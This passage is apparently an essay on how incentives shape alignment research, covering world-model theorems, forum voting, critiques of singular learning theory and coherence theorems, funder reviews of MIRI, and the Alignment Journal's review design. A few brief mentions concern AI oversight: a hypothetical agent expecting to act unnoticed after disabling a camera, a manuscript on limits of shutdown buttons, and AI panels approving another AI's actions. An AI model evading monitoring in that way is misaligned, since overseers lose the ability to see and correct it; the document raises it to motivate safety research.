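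A more recent theorem does better on Shah's list. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can handle a sufficiently wide range of tasks must have learned a world model, an internal model of how its environment responds to its actions. They also give an algorithm for recovering that model.

An agent's choices can reveal such a model. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and it can choose one of two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or the door opens more than k times. A capable robot will choose the second goal if k is 50 and the first if k is 90, switching at around 70. An observer who varies k can therefore learn that the robot treats the door as opening about 70% of the time, without looking inside the robot.

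*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project that trains language models to simulate the environments in which AI agents work, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. The project aims to make agents more capable, and the theorem supports that work less than the citation suggests. If every general agent contains a world model, developers who make an agent general in some other way will get one anyway. The theorem doesn't show that training a model to simulate environments is a good way to make agents general. Only experiments can show that, so the citation may be more decoration than a reason for the project.

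The theorem also has a consequence that researchers can partly test. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour depends on its internal activity, so the world model of a sufficiently general agent must be encoded there. Researchers can look for it, but if they don't find it, they might have looked in the wrong way, or the agent might not have been general enough. A world model recovered from the agent's behaviour is easier to test, because researchers can compare its predictions with what happens in the environment. If the robot's choices imply that the door opens on 70% of pushes, but it opens on only 40%, either the robot is less capable than it seemed or the method has failed.

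The algorithm is a concrete proposal, and Richens and colleagues hope that later versions could make agents safer and easier to understand. For instance, before an agent gets near a camera, a developer might discover that it expects nobody to notice its actions once it has switched the camera off.

The main weakness of Richens and colleagues' algorithm is that it scales poorly. A full model of an environment with 1,000 states and 10 possible actions contains 10 million probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An agent that browses the web faces vastly more states. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work.

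*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe their whole environment, as Turner and Tadepalli did for power-seeking. This makes the theorem more relevant, since real agents rarely can. But a developer who wants to examine an agent next month needs an algorithm that runs on it at a reasonable price, and proving the theorem under weaker assumptions doesn't provide one.

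## What forum-based alignment research rewards

Turner could use LessWrong to publish his regrets about the power-seeking theorems without anyone's permission. Conferences have no regular place for an author to say that an accepted paper rested on a mistaken assumption. Forum posts also don't have to be new, difficult or finished, so people can speculate in plain words and see how readers respond. If conference reviewing pushes alignment researchers towards formalism, forums should relieve some of that pressure, but forum posts are also rewarded with votes, and few voters can check hard mathematics.

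### Votes, curation and reputation

LessWrong users can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one, and a strong vote counts for more if the voter has a lot of karma. A very popular author's strong vote can count about ten times as much as a newcomer's ordinary vote. People whose earlier posts did well therefore have more say over which posts do well next, which resembles the feedback that Akerlof describes among journal editors. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

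Moderators curate a few posts a week, which brings those posts many more readers. Once a year, users also review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have held up. This review probably favours relevance more than any other part of the system, because readers have had time to find out whether they ever used an idea. NIPS did something similar when it honoured Rahimi and Recht's ten-year-old paper, but conferences do this for very few papers. The forum's review still comes after only a year or two, which is a short time for judging a theorem about agents that nobody has built.

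A good reputation on the forums may also help people get grants and jobs, since many alignment grantmakers and employers read the same posts. There are no good figures on how much it helps.

Votes are a poor way to catch errors that few readers can see. Suppose 40 people like the introduction to a mathematical post and give it one point each. Two specialists read the proof, decide that the theorem doesn't support the introduction, and take off six points each. The post still has 28 points, and unless the specialists also comment, other readers can't tell that the only people who read the proof voted against the post. If the mistake had been written in plain words, many of the 40 would have noticed it. The lack of expert review is one reason some alignment researchers want a journal.

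No published study seems to measure how readers vote on mathematical posts. Posts and scores are public, so someone could count the equations in each post and compare scores among posts by the same author. Equations might well lower a post's score, because readers who get lost usually leave without voting. But they could also raise it, because a reader who would never finish a proof can still be impressed that one exists.

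### The criticism of singular learning theory

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Skalse (2023) explained why he doubted the significance of one of the field's more mathematical research programmes. Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. In a neural network, many settings can compute the same function, so some solutions occupy more of the parameter space than others.

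The theory measures the room around a solution with a number, λ, called the learning coefficient. Near a given solution, the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. A solution with a smaller λ has more almost-perfect settings around it, so with enough data, learning comes to favor it. Supporters of the theory treat a small λ as a kind of simplicity.

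Skalse objects that such a solution need not be simple in any ordinary sense. His example has 15 parameters, but an invented one with a single parameter, w, makes the same point:

f(x) = x + w(w − 1)² + 100w × x(x − 1).

Suppose the learner only sees data at two points, where f(0) should be 0 and f(1) should be 1. Both w = 0 and w = 1 fit this data perfectly. With w = 0, the function is the straight line f(x) = x, which gives 0.5 halfway between the points. With w = 1, it is a steep curve that passes through the same two points but drops to −24.5 halfway between them.

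If w is slightly off 0, the outputs at the two data points are wrong by about w, but if it is slightly off 1, they are wrong by only about the square of the difference between w and 1. The table shows how wide a range of settings the learner can accept around each solution.

| Largest error allowed at the data points | Band around w = 0 (line) | Band around w = 1 (curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
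| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

As more data at the two points make the learner stricter, it prefers the curve to the line by a factor of 10 and then 100. Measured by squared error, λ is 1/2 for the line and 1/4 for the curve. The theory correctly predicts this learner's behavior, but it doesn't explain why learners make sensible guesses at x = 0.5.

In the comments under *My criticism of singular learning theory*, a defender of the theory separated two questions. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can do well on new data at all. The other is why neural networks, in particular, do well on the data people care about. The defender thought the theory came close to answering the first question, with gaps such as its theorems being about Bayesian learners with unlimited data, whereas people train networks on limited data in small steps. The defender agreed that the existing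 results were far from answering the second question. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

The two of them then looked at two explanatory posts written for forum readers, "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" and "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". The defender thought the technical passages in both were sound, but conceded that readers could easily conclude that the theory had answered the second question, as some people at a meeting in Berkeley apparently had. The defender called this a disservice to the research and offered to talk to the authors about adding context.

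Carroll, who wrote the post about Occam's razor, defended the title. Almost nobody had heard of the theory at the time, and he thought it better to get readers' attention first and explain the details later than to obscure the subject with caveats. Skalse conceded that his polynomial example was pathological. He also agreed that a small learning coefficient probably does go with simplicity in real neural networks, but argued that the theorems don't show this.

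Another defender argued that the theory's predictions concern the landscape of errors that a learner moves through, and that experiments sometimes confirm them. According to *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Patrick Forré suggested a table comparing what people want with what the theory currently provides. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory's prediction is exact in the limit of unlimited data, but warns that with limited data the error could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters.

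Conference review forms don't require anything like Forré's table. Participants in the forum thread produced most of one in public, and both sides changed their claims. But that required someone who understood the mathematics and was willing to write a long attack on it, and by then some readers had already drawn the wrong conclusion. Skalse thought the vast majority of readers would never study the mathematics closely enough to understand it.

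Here the forum arguably rewarded a bold headline, which the mathematics made credible. A post called "Why some models with too many parameters have the capacity to generalise" would have been accurate but would probably have found fewer readers. The research programme survived the criticism, and deserved to if it is useful for other things. Skalse himself expected it to help explain sudden changes during training. In May 2024, AXRP ran an episode about it with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, which covered those changes as well as generalisation.

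### The coherence theorems

Authors can also borrow authority from theorems they don't prove or even state. For years, people on the forums argued that advanced AI would pursue goals consistently because inconsistent agents lose out. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs this argument to defend a version of it against earlier objections from Rohin Shah and others.

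Two years later, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, criticized the mathematics behind it in *There are no coherence theorems*. He said that the AI safety community had been discussing such arguments for about fifteen years. Papers and posts often cited theorems said to show that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or risk choosing a strategy worse than another available one. Authors tended to be vague about which theorems they meant. Thornley argued that this was because no such theorems exist, and that anyone who had tried to be precise would have found this out.

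John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one theorem that people had in mind. An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a number and chooses the gamble with the highest average. The theorem shows that an agent's preferences can be described this way exactly when they meet four conditions. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't imply that anything bad happens to an agent with incomplete preferences. That takes a separate argument, usually that a series of trades would leave the agent worse off.

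Suppose someone can have a research job, the same job with a $1,000 bonus, or a teaching job. She prefers the research job with the bonus to the one without it, but has no settled preference between teaching and either research job. She isn't indifferent, because if she were indifferent between teaching and the research job without the bonus, she would prefer the research job with the bonus to teaching. She might trade the research job with the bonus for teaching, since she doesn't prefer either, and then trade teaching for the research job without the bonus for the same reason. She would then have lost $1,000 through two trades that both looked acceptable.

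Thornley replies that she can avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the research job with the bonus, so she refuses to take it without the bonus and keeps teaching. Nobody can lead her into the bad trade, even though her preferences are still incomplete. No set of utilities describes them, because teaching would have to be worth the same as two jobs that differ in value.

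Readers disagreed about how much this showed. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic called the title plainly wrong. The critic thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and had not dealt with other ways of showing that inconsistent agents lose out. Others objected that he had defined a coherence theorem too narrowly. Some theorems show that agents who avoid a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour have a particular kind of consistency, and people could reasonably call those coherence theorems.

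John Wentworth, a LessWrong author and alignment researcher, later tried to supply a coherence theorem. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a small world where the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and where the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. Because Wentworth wrote down these assumptions, readers can ask how closely a real AI system would match them. Forum authors who cited "coherence theorems" in general had not given readers assumptions to examine.

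Thornley seems right about the narrow question. Completeness is an assumption of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the theorem can't show that agents with incomplete preferences do badly. His critics may still be right that some pressure pushes agents towards consistency, but that argument has to be weighed against others, and calling it a theorem suggested that the question was already settled. Lipton and Steinhardt made the same complaint about machine learning papers that cite the no free lunch theorem for conclusions it doesn't support.

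Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their proof in the 1940s, and any reader could have looked up its assumptions, but most presumably trusted the people who cited it. One EA Forum reader especially enjoyed Thornley's appendix and found it informative that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a prominent source of the argument, could write with such authority and still be wrong, if Thornley was right. A reader who can't check the theorems has to decide whether to trust Thornley, much as other readers had to decide whether to trust Yudkowsky.

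### Outside reviewers read MIRI's papers

Forum readers can decline to judge work they can't follow, but funders have to decide whether to pay for it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that did much of the work on agent foundations. It found MIRI's research especially difficult to assess, so it arranged a review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months.

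Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers for some of the papers. Four of the funder's technical advisers also reviewed them: Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who later wrote the critique of machine learning scholarship with Lipton. One of the funder's staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

The funder asked the two groups different questions. The outsiders had to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, and how hard it would be for someone else to get them. They also had to say how much the results improved the understanding of good reasoning under "deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by someone who can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Only the advisers had to judge whether the work would help make AI safe. Their form marked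 significance as most important and comments on difficulty as optional.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews that the funder could publish. One paper presented software in which a logical system can reason about its own proofs. The other two dealt with assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to settle, such as a probability of 1/10 that some very distant digit of π is a 7. "Inductive Coherence" tried to make such probabilities consistent with logical relations between claims, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" tried to make them reflect patterns in earlier answers.

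| Paper | Difficulty, according to outside reviewers | Promise for safety, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning software | About 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One said fairly typical, the other less promising than usual |
| "Inductive Coherence" | One gave no answer and the other couldn't judge | Between no special relevance and less promising than usual |
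| "Asymptotic Convergence" | A couple of weeks for an expert, or a day or two for a graduate student | Less promising than usual or no special relevance |

The adviser who found the software paper less promising than usual also thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. They expected powerful AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb, so they thought a puzzle about systems that prove theorems probably wouldn't arise. The review form had a separate question about relevance, and the adviser didn't rate the paper highly on it despite the paper's technical difficulty. This is a single case, and the advisers knew the field unusually well, but it suggests that changing review forms could help.

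Difficulty was harder to judge than Akerlof's account of committees might suggest. Two outside reviewers read the same paper about delayed answers. One thought an expert such as a junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. The first reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, but suspected it could be repaired with considerable effort. MIRI later posted clarifications.

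The outside reviewers also said a good deal about relevance, at least to the problem the papers claimed to address. One thought it nearly self-defeating to study reasoners with limited computing power using a method that requires unlimited computing power. Another pointed out that the running time of the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" grows doubly exponentially. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that earlier ideal theories couldn't be computed at all, so he counted a hopelessly slow algorithm as progress. He and the reviewer could agree that the proof was correct and still disagree about whether it brought anyone closer to a useful theory.

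Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and compared its total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. More tentatively, it thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers were most sceptical of the agenda's value if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years. Some of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers, such as MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem.

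### How MIRI answered

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. It added that the two papers on probability had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result that combines the advantages of both. MIRI thought that if reviewers couldn't see that the papers were steps in the right direction, either it had explained them badly or their importance was hard to assess from the papers alone.

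MIRI had expected something like this. Before the reviews, Soares estimated a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call "Inductive Coherence" good, and an 8% chance for the paper on delays. He expected reviewers to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they didn't understand what problem it solved. His other predictions were less accurate. He gave the software paper a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got one. He also said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws.

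Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had gone further in an email before the reviews. He wrote that real progress in AI safety mostly looks like conceptual clarity, and that techniques for a safe AI would probably have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have invented themselves. When one of MIRI's own solutions looked hard, he took it as a sign that the researchers were still confused. He contrasted this approach with choosing problems that yield proofs resembling "costly signals of intelligence". The theoretical computer scientists who defended conceptual contributions in 2008 had made a similar point about good ideas seeming obvious afterwards.

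So at least one leading figure in agent foundations shared the complaint against impressive formalism. His standard is convenient for MIRI, though, because a result that outsiders find trivial may be one of the simple cores, and one they find difficult counts as a step towards one. Researchers still have to show that the simple idea helps with a real system.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. The decision owed a lot to a very positive review of logical induction by a researcher who cared about AI safety and was regarded as outstanding in the machine learning community. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research's value, given its advisers' opinions on balance. But it now saw a more robust case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable, and it worried less that a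 large grant would look like an endorsement.

A funder that can't easily judge relevance is right to treat an excellent researcher's enthusiasm as some evidence of it. The episode also shows how much one respected reader can influence funding. The funder didn't cite the forums' votes or comments among its reasons for either grant.

### Research without readers

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that the organization would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it can take years to find out whether they do. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in private, where they didn't have to worry about that risk.

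Soares, who wrote the update, gave other reasons that concerned the audience. He thought that explaining half-formed ideas and justifying intuitions to outsiders slowed the research, and that imagining what other people will think of one's work takes a lot of mental effort. Logical induction mattered to him because MIRI had become a little less confused about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, not because of the algorithm or any theorem in the paper. He knew of no AI venue that would publish a paper for making its readers less confused, partly because new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated.

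Soares then apologized for the effect on his own papers, saying that those he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what had confused him and how the result helped. This is some of the more direct testimony that publishing can separate formalism from its purpose. If he is right, the theorems were relevant to a question he cared about, but he left the question out because he was writing for a venue. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers complained that "Inductive Coherence" didn't even suggest that it was about safety. But Soares was also explaining why reviewers had been unimpressed, and he may just have been bad at explaining why his work mattered.

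Keeping results private removes the temptation to impress strangers, but it also prevents strangers from finding gaps in proofs or asking what a theorem is for. MIRI acknowledged that it would lose collaborators outside the organization and called this a serious drawback. Donors had even less evidence for judging its work than before. People outside MIRI also couldn't use the policy to test the strong claim. Researchers who write theorems only to impress outsiders should stop when outsiders can't see them, but outsiders had no way to check whether they stopped.

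### Easy problems and central ones

In a December 2024 LessWrong post that he called a postmortem of the alignment field, Wentworth argued that the field selects for problems people can make progress on, at the expense of the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives advanced AI. Newcomers who try the central problems tend to make no progress, while those who pick something easier soon have results to show. The second group grows and teaches the next newcomers what alignment research looks like.

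Wentworth, like LeCun, used the image of someone looking for lost keys under a street light, but in his version the easy place to look is mostly tractable work with current AI models. If he is right, forums, fellowships and grants reward any visible progress, and they reward formalism only when it is the quickest way to show progress.

Wentworth's argument depends on knowing which problems are central, and researchers disagree about that. Redwood's work on AI control, which Shah's team found very useful, is tractable, and people who expect companies to rely on monitoring their AI systems will also consider it central. Wentworth can reply that monitoring won't contain a system much smarter than its monitors, but that dispute is about how AI will develop and has little to do with incentives.

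Tractable work also lets people find out that they are wrong. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers made a similar argument in 2016, using the example of Q-learning, a popular way to train AI agents. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good the agent's situation is. Researchers found a correction, tried it on modern systems and saw performance improve. The adviser thought that good research on faulty reasoning would look like this, and would study how a real system behaves in the time it has rather than what it would conclude given unlimited time.

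Soares agreed that such research was worth doing, but he expected the machine learning community to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI could contribute more elsewhere. Wentworth could give the same reply, and it is a good one wherever companies need the result for their products. It is weaker for problems that only safety researchers care about, some of which are tractable and still neglected.

Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, who could start making progress on the harder problems. That may be necessary if the central problems are mathematical. But technical skill is already the easiest quality for evaluators to see, and a physicist who can prove difficult theorems may be no better than anyone else at judging which theorems would help.

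## Journals that try to join forum and academy

The organizers of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical alignment research, want expert reviewers for work that most forum readers can't check. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, some academics find alignment research sloppy and say it keeps reinventing known results, while some alignment researchers find academics slow, unwilling to face the hard problems and too fond of the trappings of scholarship. The organizers see a good deal of truth in both complaints. They hoped to give authors reviews as careful as a good referee's and as fast as forum comments, written by people who want to read the paper.

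### The first two issues

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley in 2024. Its proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear, a delay the organizers called silly. They now think two months should be the limit. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Such reviewers are especially likely to judge a paper by how difficult it is. The organizers also struggled to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the quality was good.

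The organizers offered to pay reviewers for the second issue, which came from the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. A useful review would earn $200 and an excellent one $400, whether it was favourable or not. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper, the cost came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, perhaps because of the conference deadline, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The organizers wondered whether payment should depend on the whole exchange. By April 2026 they had neither paid the reviewers nor asked them what they thought of the scheme, so it is hard to tell what the offer achieved.

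They also dropped the usual demand for novelty. When a reader proposed a paper comparing the many definitions of "agent", an organizer replied that the question was "Is this worth writing?", not whether it was novel enough to publish. The organizer said it would be worth writing if at least a few researchers found it significantly more useful than existing work. Such a comparison needs no theorem, but it could stop two theorists from proving results about different things under the same name.

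### Telling readers what a theorem is for

In March 2026, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that ILIAD helps to run. The journal keeps ILIAD's most unusual feature, the reviewer abstract, which it now calls a review summary. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs on what the paper does, what its weaknesses are and who should read it, and the journal publishes them next to the authors' abstract. At other venues, readers usually learn only that the venue accepted the paper, even though reviewers may have spent many hours on it.

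Publishing a reviewer's summary with each paper could make spurious theorems less attractive. At most venues, an author whose spurious theorem passes review keeps the benefit, even if a reviewer privately thought it irrelevant. A published summary lets the reviewer warn everyone who opens the paper.

The Alignment Journal has posted three examples from ODYSSEY. One concerns a paper on when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would not want to rewrite itself. Such an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warns that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Anticlimactic proofs might have counted against the paper at a conference, but Herrmann thinks its value lies in clarifying concepts, such as what makes a decision problem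 fair.

Another paper models how general abilities could appear abruptly once a neural network is large enough. Its reviewer, Rif Saurous, finds that it has a lot of algebra but little intuition. He points out that the paper doesn't explain the sudden jump, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic or how much to believe the model. Readers see these doubts about the model's relevance before they reach the algebra.

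The journal chose these examples to show how useful the summaries can be, so others may be blander. Authors who can't agree on the wording may withdraw their paper, which gives reviewers a reason to be gentle. The organizers expected arguments over the ODYSSEY summaries but had very few, perhaps because the criticism was fair or because it was mild.

### Paying for a careful reading

The journal expects to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each. Its founders posted one possible schedule:

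payment = m × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the summary,

where m is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and the deadline is four weeks. The base for a 20-page paper is $500. A standard review that arrives after three weeks earns $500 + $100 = $600. An excellent one that arrives after two weeks, by the reviewer who also writes the summary, earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. More than half of the $900 difference is for quality, as judged by the editor and perhaps by the authors or other reviewers.

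The page count excludes appendices, which matters for long proofs. Applied to the sepsis papers, with nine pages of main text for the theorem, the schedule gives these amounts for a review delivered on the deadline:

| Paper | Pages counted | Standard review | Excellent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, with its 30-page proof in an appendix | 9 | $280 | $560 |
| Theorem, with the proof in the main text | 39 | $880 | $1,760 |
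| Note on refitting the model | 2 | $140 | $280 |

A reviewer who checks every line of the appendix earns no more than one who skips it, unless the editor notices and calls the review excellent. The founders say they may adjust the page count for cases like this. A harder problem to fix is that reviewers are paid according to how much they read, while finding out whether a hospital needs the result takes about as long for the note as for the theorem.

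Paying reviewers by the page does discourage one kind of showing off, leaving a proof long to display the work. An editor with unpaid reviewers has little reason to object, but one with a budget will notice that the long version costs three times as much to review. The founders think it can be appropriate for editors to favour short papers for this reason.

The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also warn that editors might be generous to their friends and that outsiders might see the scheme as a way to pocket charitable money. Another problem they list is that many government employees, including most at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept payment, though they could have it donated to a nonprofit. The founders call the scheme an experiment and expect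 to change or scrap it if they see perverse effects.

### Finding reviewers who know the problem

Paying reviewers can make them more careful, but a paid computer vision specialist still may not know what decision theorists need. The journal therefore announces each paper that passes an editor's first check and lets any researcher volunteer to review it. Editors choose among the volunteers. They can also invite reviewers the authors suggest, typically at most one per paper, and they use language models to look for candidates in neighbouring fields.

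The invented review from earlier shows why this might matter more than payment. There, the reviewer's impression of importance had an error with a standard deviation of 2, and authors did better by adding hardness. If a well-matched reviewer had an error of 1, her best estimate of a paper's value would be

score = 0.5i + 0.2h.

An author with a month left could then add 0.5 to the expected score by raising importance but only 0.3 by raising hardness, and would choose importance. The author would switch from hardness to importance once the error falls below about 1.5, where the weight on importance, 1/(1 + error²), passes 0.3. Reviewers would only have to judge importance somewhat better to change the author's choice.

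Volunteers may also be the people most attached to a topic. Someone who has spent years on updateless decision theory can say whether a paper advances it, but is unlikely to conclude that the subject is a dead end. The founders think this bias is probably smaller than it is with reviewers suggested by authors, which is plausible. Even so, an editor who wants to know whether a line of work helps with alignment needs at least one reviewer from outside it.

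The journal also plans a few awards, some given on acceptance and others, such as paper of the year, given later. Its founders want a modest bar for acceptance, so without awards the best authors might go elsewhere. Waiting to give some awards lets editors see whether anyone has used a result. But most of the prestige would then come from a few editors, and the founders concede that authors would find those decisions less transparent and harder to appeal than a reviewer's verdict.

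### What AI reviewers are good at

Authors and reviewers may use AI freely. The Alignment Journal plans to use it mainly to find errors that an editor can quickly confirm, before a paper goes to reviewers. If this proves accurate, the software may eventually return faulty papers to their authors automatically. The journal may also buy a specialized AI report on each paper for about $30, and show it to reviewers only after they have filed their own reports, so that it doesn't influence them.

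AAAI, a large AI conference, tried something similar for its 2026 meeting. It gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, with no score, for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in finding technical errors. About half of the reviewers said the AI missed things a human would catch, and 13.8% said it changed their evaluation. Its typical faults included nitpicking and weak judgement of novelty and significance.

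So AI reviewers, like human ones, seem to judge correctness better than importance. They could still help by checking proofs for gaps, which would give people more time to ask what a theorem is for. But software that always finds one more flaw could also make review worse by adding to the trend Ellison described, in which referees keep asking for more polish. In an experiment at ICLR in 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, for example where a comment was vague. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. A journal could use a similar system to ask reviewers who praise a theorem which claim it supports.

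### What counts as valuable

In March, the founders said the journal would judge papers mainly on theoretical soundness and on whether they deepen understanding. They didn't have much confidence in anyone's ability to assess a paper's long-term effect on the world. That is honest, but the second criterion would exclude few correct theorems, because nearly all of them deepen someone's understanding of something.

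The Alignment Journal's criteria, published in September, are stricter. Papers must be correct and offer insight, but the insight need not be strictly new, so a good synthesis can qualify. Papers must also be valuable enough that at least some alignment researchers have nothing better to read now. The founders add that it isn't enough for a paper to be useful to someone at some time. This rules out the sepsis theorist's best defence, that a better constant may one day make the bound informative. The standard is also much higher than TMLR's, which requires only that some readers be interested.

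The test's weakness is that it depends on who the readers are. If ten people work on the same formal framework, each new theorem about it may well be the most valuable thing for the other nine to read. All ten could pass the test for years without helping anyone build a safer system. A reviewer from outside the framework might notice this, but the test doesn't require one.

The journal's scope favours formalism more openly. A paper's main claim should remain significant without any particular model, data set or benchmark. Examples include a theorem, an impossibility result, a formal framework and a protocol with an analysed guarantee. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim, and the journal especially welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. But editors will reject, without review, reports of what researchers found inside a model if the reports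 make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also reject, without review, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory.

The founders favor theory because machine learning conferences already publish plenty of experiments, and a finding about one model may be out of date within months. But this gives an author with a good experiment an incentive to attach some theory to get past the editor, which is how spurious theorems come about. The main protection is the review summary, where reviewers can embarrass the author by pointing out that the theory adds nothing, though the author still gets the publication.

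The most promising part of the journal's scope is negative results, which include counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. The Adam counterexample would have fitted easily, and a short paper by Turner on why optimal policies were the wrong place to start might have too. Theorists who can get credit for reporting that a formalism didn't work have less reason to keep proving things about it.

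### The dispute over philosophy

After the March announcement, a reader asked whether the journal would take very abstract, speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. Riedel answered that it is risky for a new journal in technical fields to publish work judged by less objective standards, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us" at the start. He acknowledged that importance is subjective even in pure mathematics, but said that people don't necessarily see it that way. He thought separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help but would be hard to get right. He wrote that there is no point in starting a journal that excludes the work that matters, and asked for examples of philosophy papers the journal should accept.

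This is the hardness bias that Akerlof attributes to economists, who he thinks stay precise to protect their rank. Riedel feared that other people would think less of a journal that published philosophy, but he wasn't saying that philosophy is less useful. His candour makes the comment better evidence for Akerlof's account than most of what economists have said about themselves, although it is a single remark by an editor about a journal that didn't yet exist.

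The caution is defensible as a starting policy. Philosophers gain little from a journal that nobody respects, and Riedel also gave better reasons. The journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field, and he asked whether reviewers could improve such papers and whether other researchers would learn anything from their acceptance. For very speculative work the answer may often be no, and a forum may suit it better. But a temporary policy could become permanent. The first editors approve later ones, and their expertise influences which topics the journal covers, so a board of mathematicians could keep choosing mathematicians even if nobody worried about appearances any longer.

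By September the journal had moved somewhat closer to the reader's view. Its scope includes moral philosophy and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. It also accepts conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", a standard that requires precision but not labour. In October, its eight senior editors included the philosopher Seth Lazar. The speculative work the reader had in mind, in areas that still lack basic concepts, would probably fail the precision test. The journal still has to show how it treats important arguments written in plain words, and it hasn't yet had much chance to do so.

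### The first submissions

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. That day, its homepage showed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. The journal had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for them. Nobody can yet tell whether its summaries and payments change what authors write.

Three of the four manuscripts centre on theorems. One extends the world-model result to agents that can't observe everything, and another gives conditions under which an agent trained to satisfy an imperfect stand-in for human values would cause a catastrophe. The fourth manuscript reviews the limitations of proposals for controlling superintelligent AI, such as shutdown buttons and debates between AI systems. The mix fits the journal's scope, but four papers are too few to show a preference, and authors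 may have sent what they expected the editors to like.

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, the remaining theorem paper, is an example of what journal reviewers will have to judge. It is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no reviewer shares the owner's goals. Suppose a company values savings and reliability equally, but one AI reviewer cares only about savings and another only about reliability. The first would approve an action that gains 1 in savings and loses 5 in reliability, leaving the company 4 worse off. If both must approve, neither quantity can fall, so the company can't lose. If one objection is allowed, the bad action passes. With two reviewers of each kind, the panel can safely allow one objection, because both reliability reviewers would object to the bad action.

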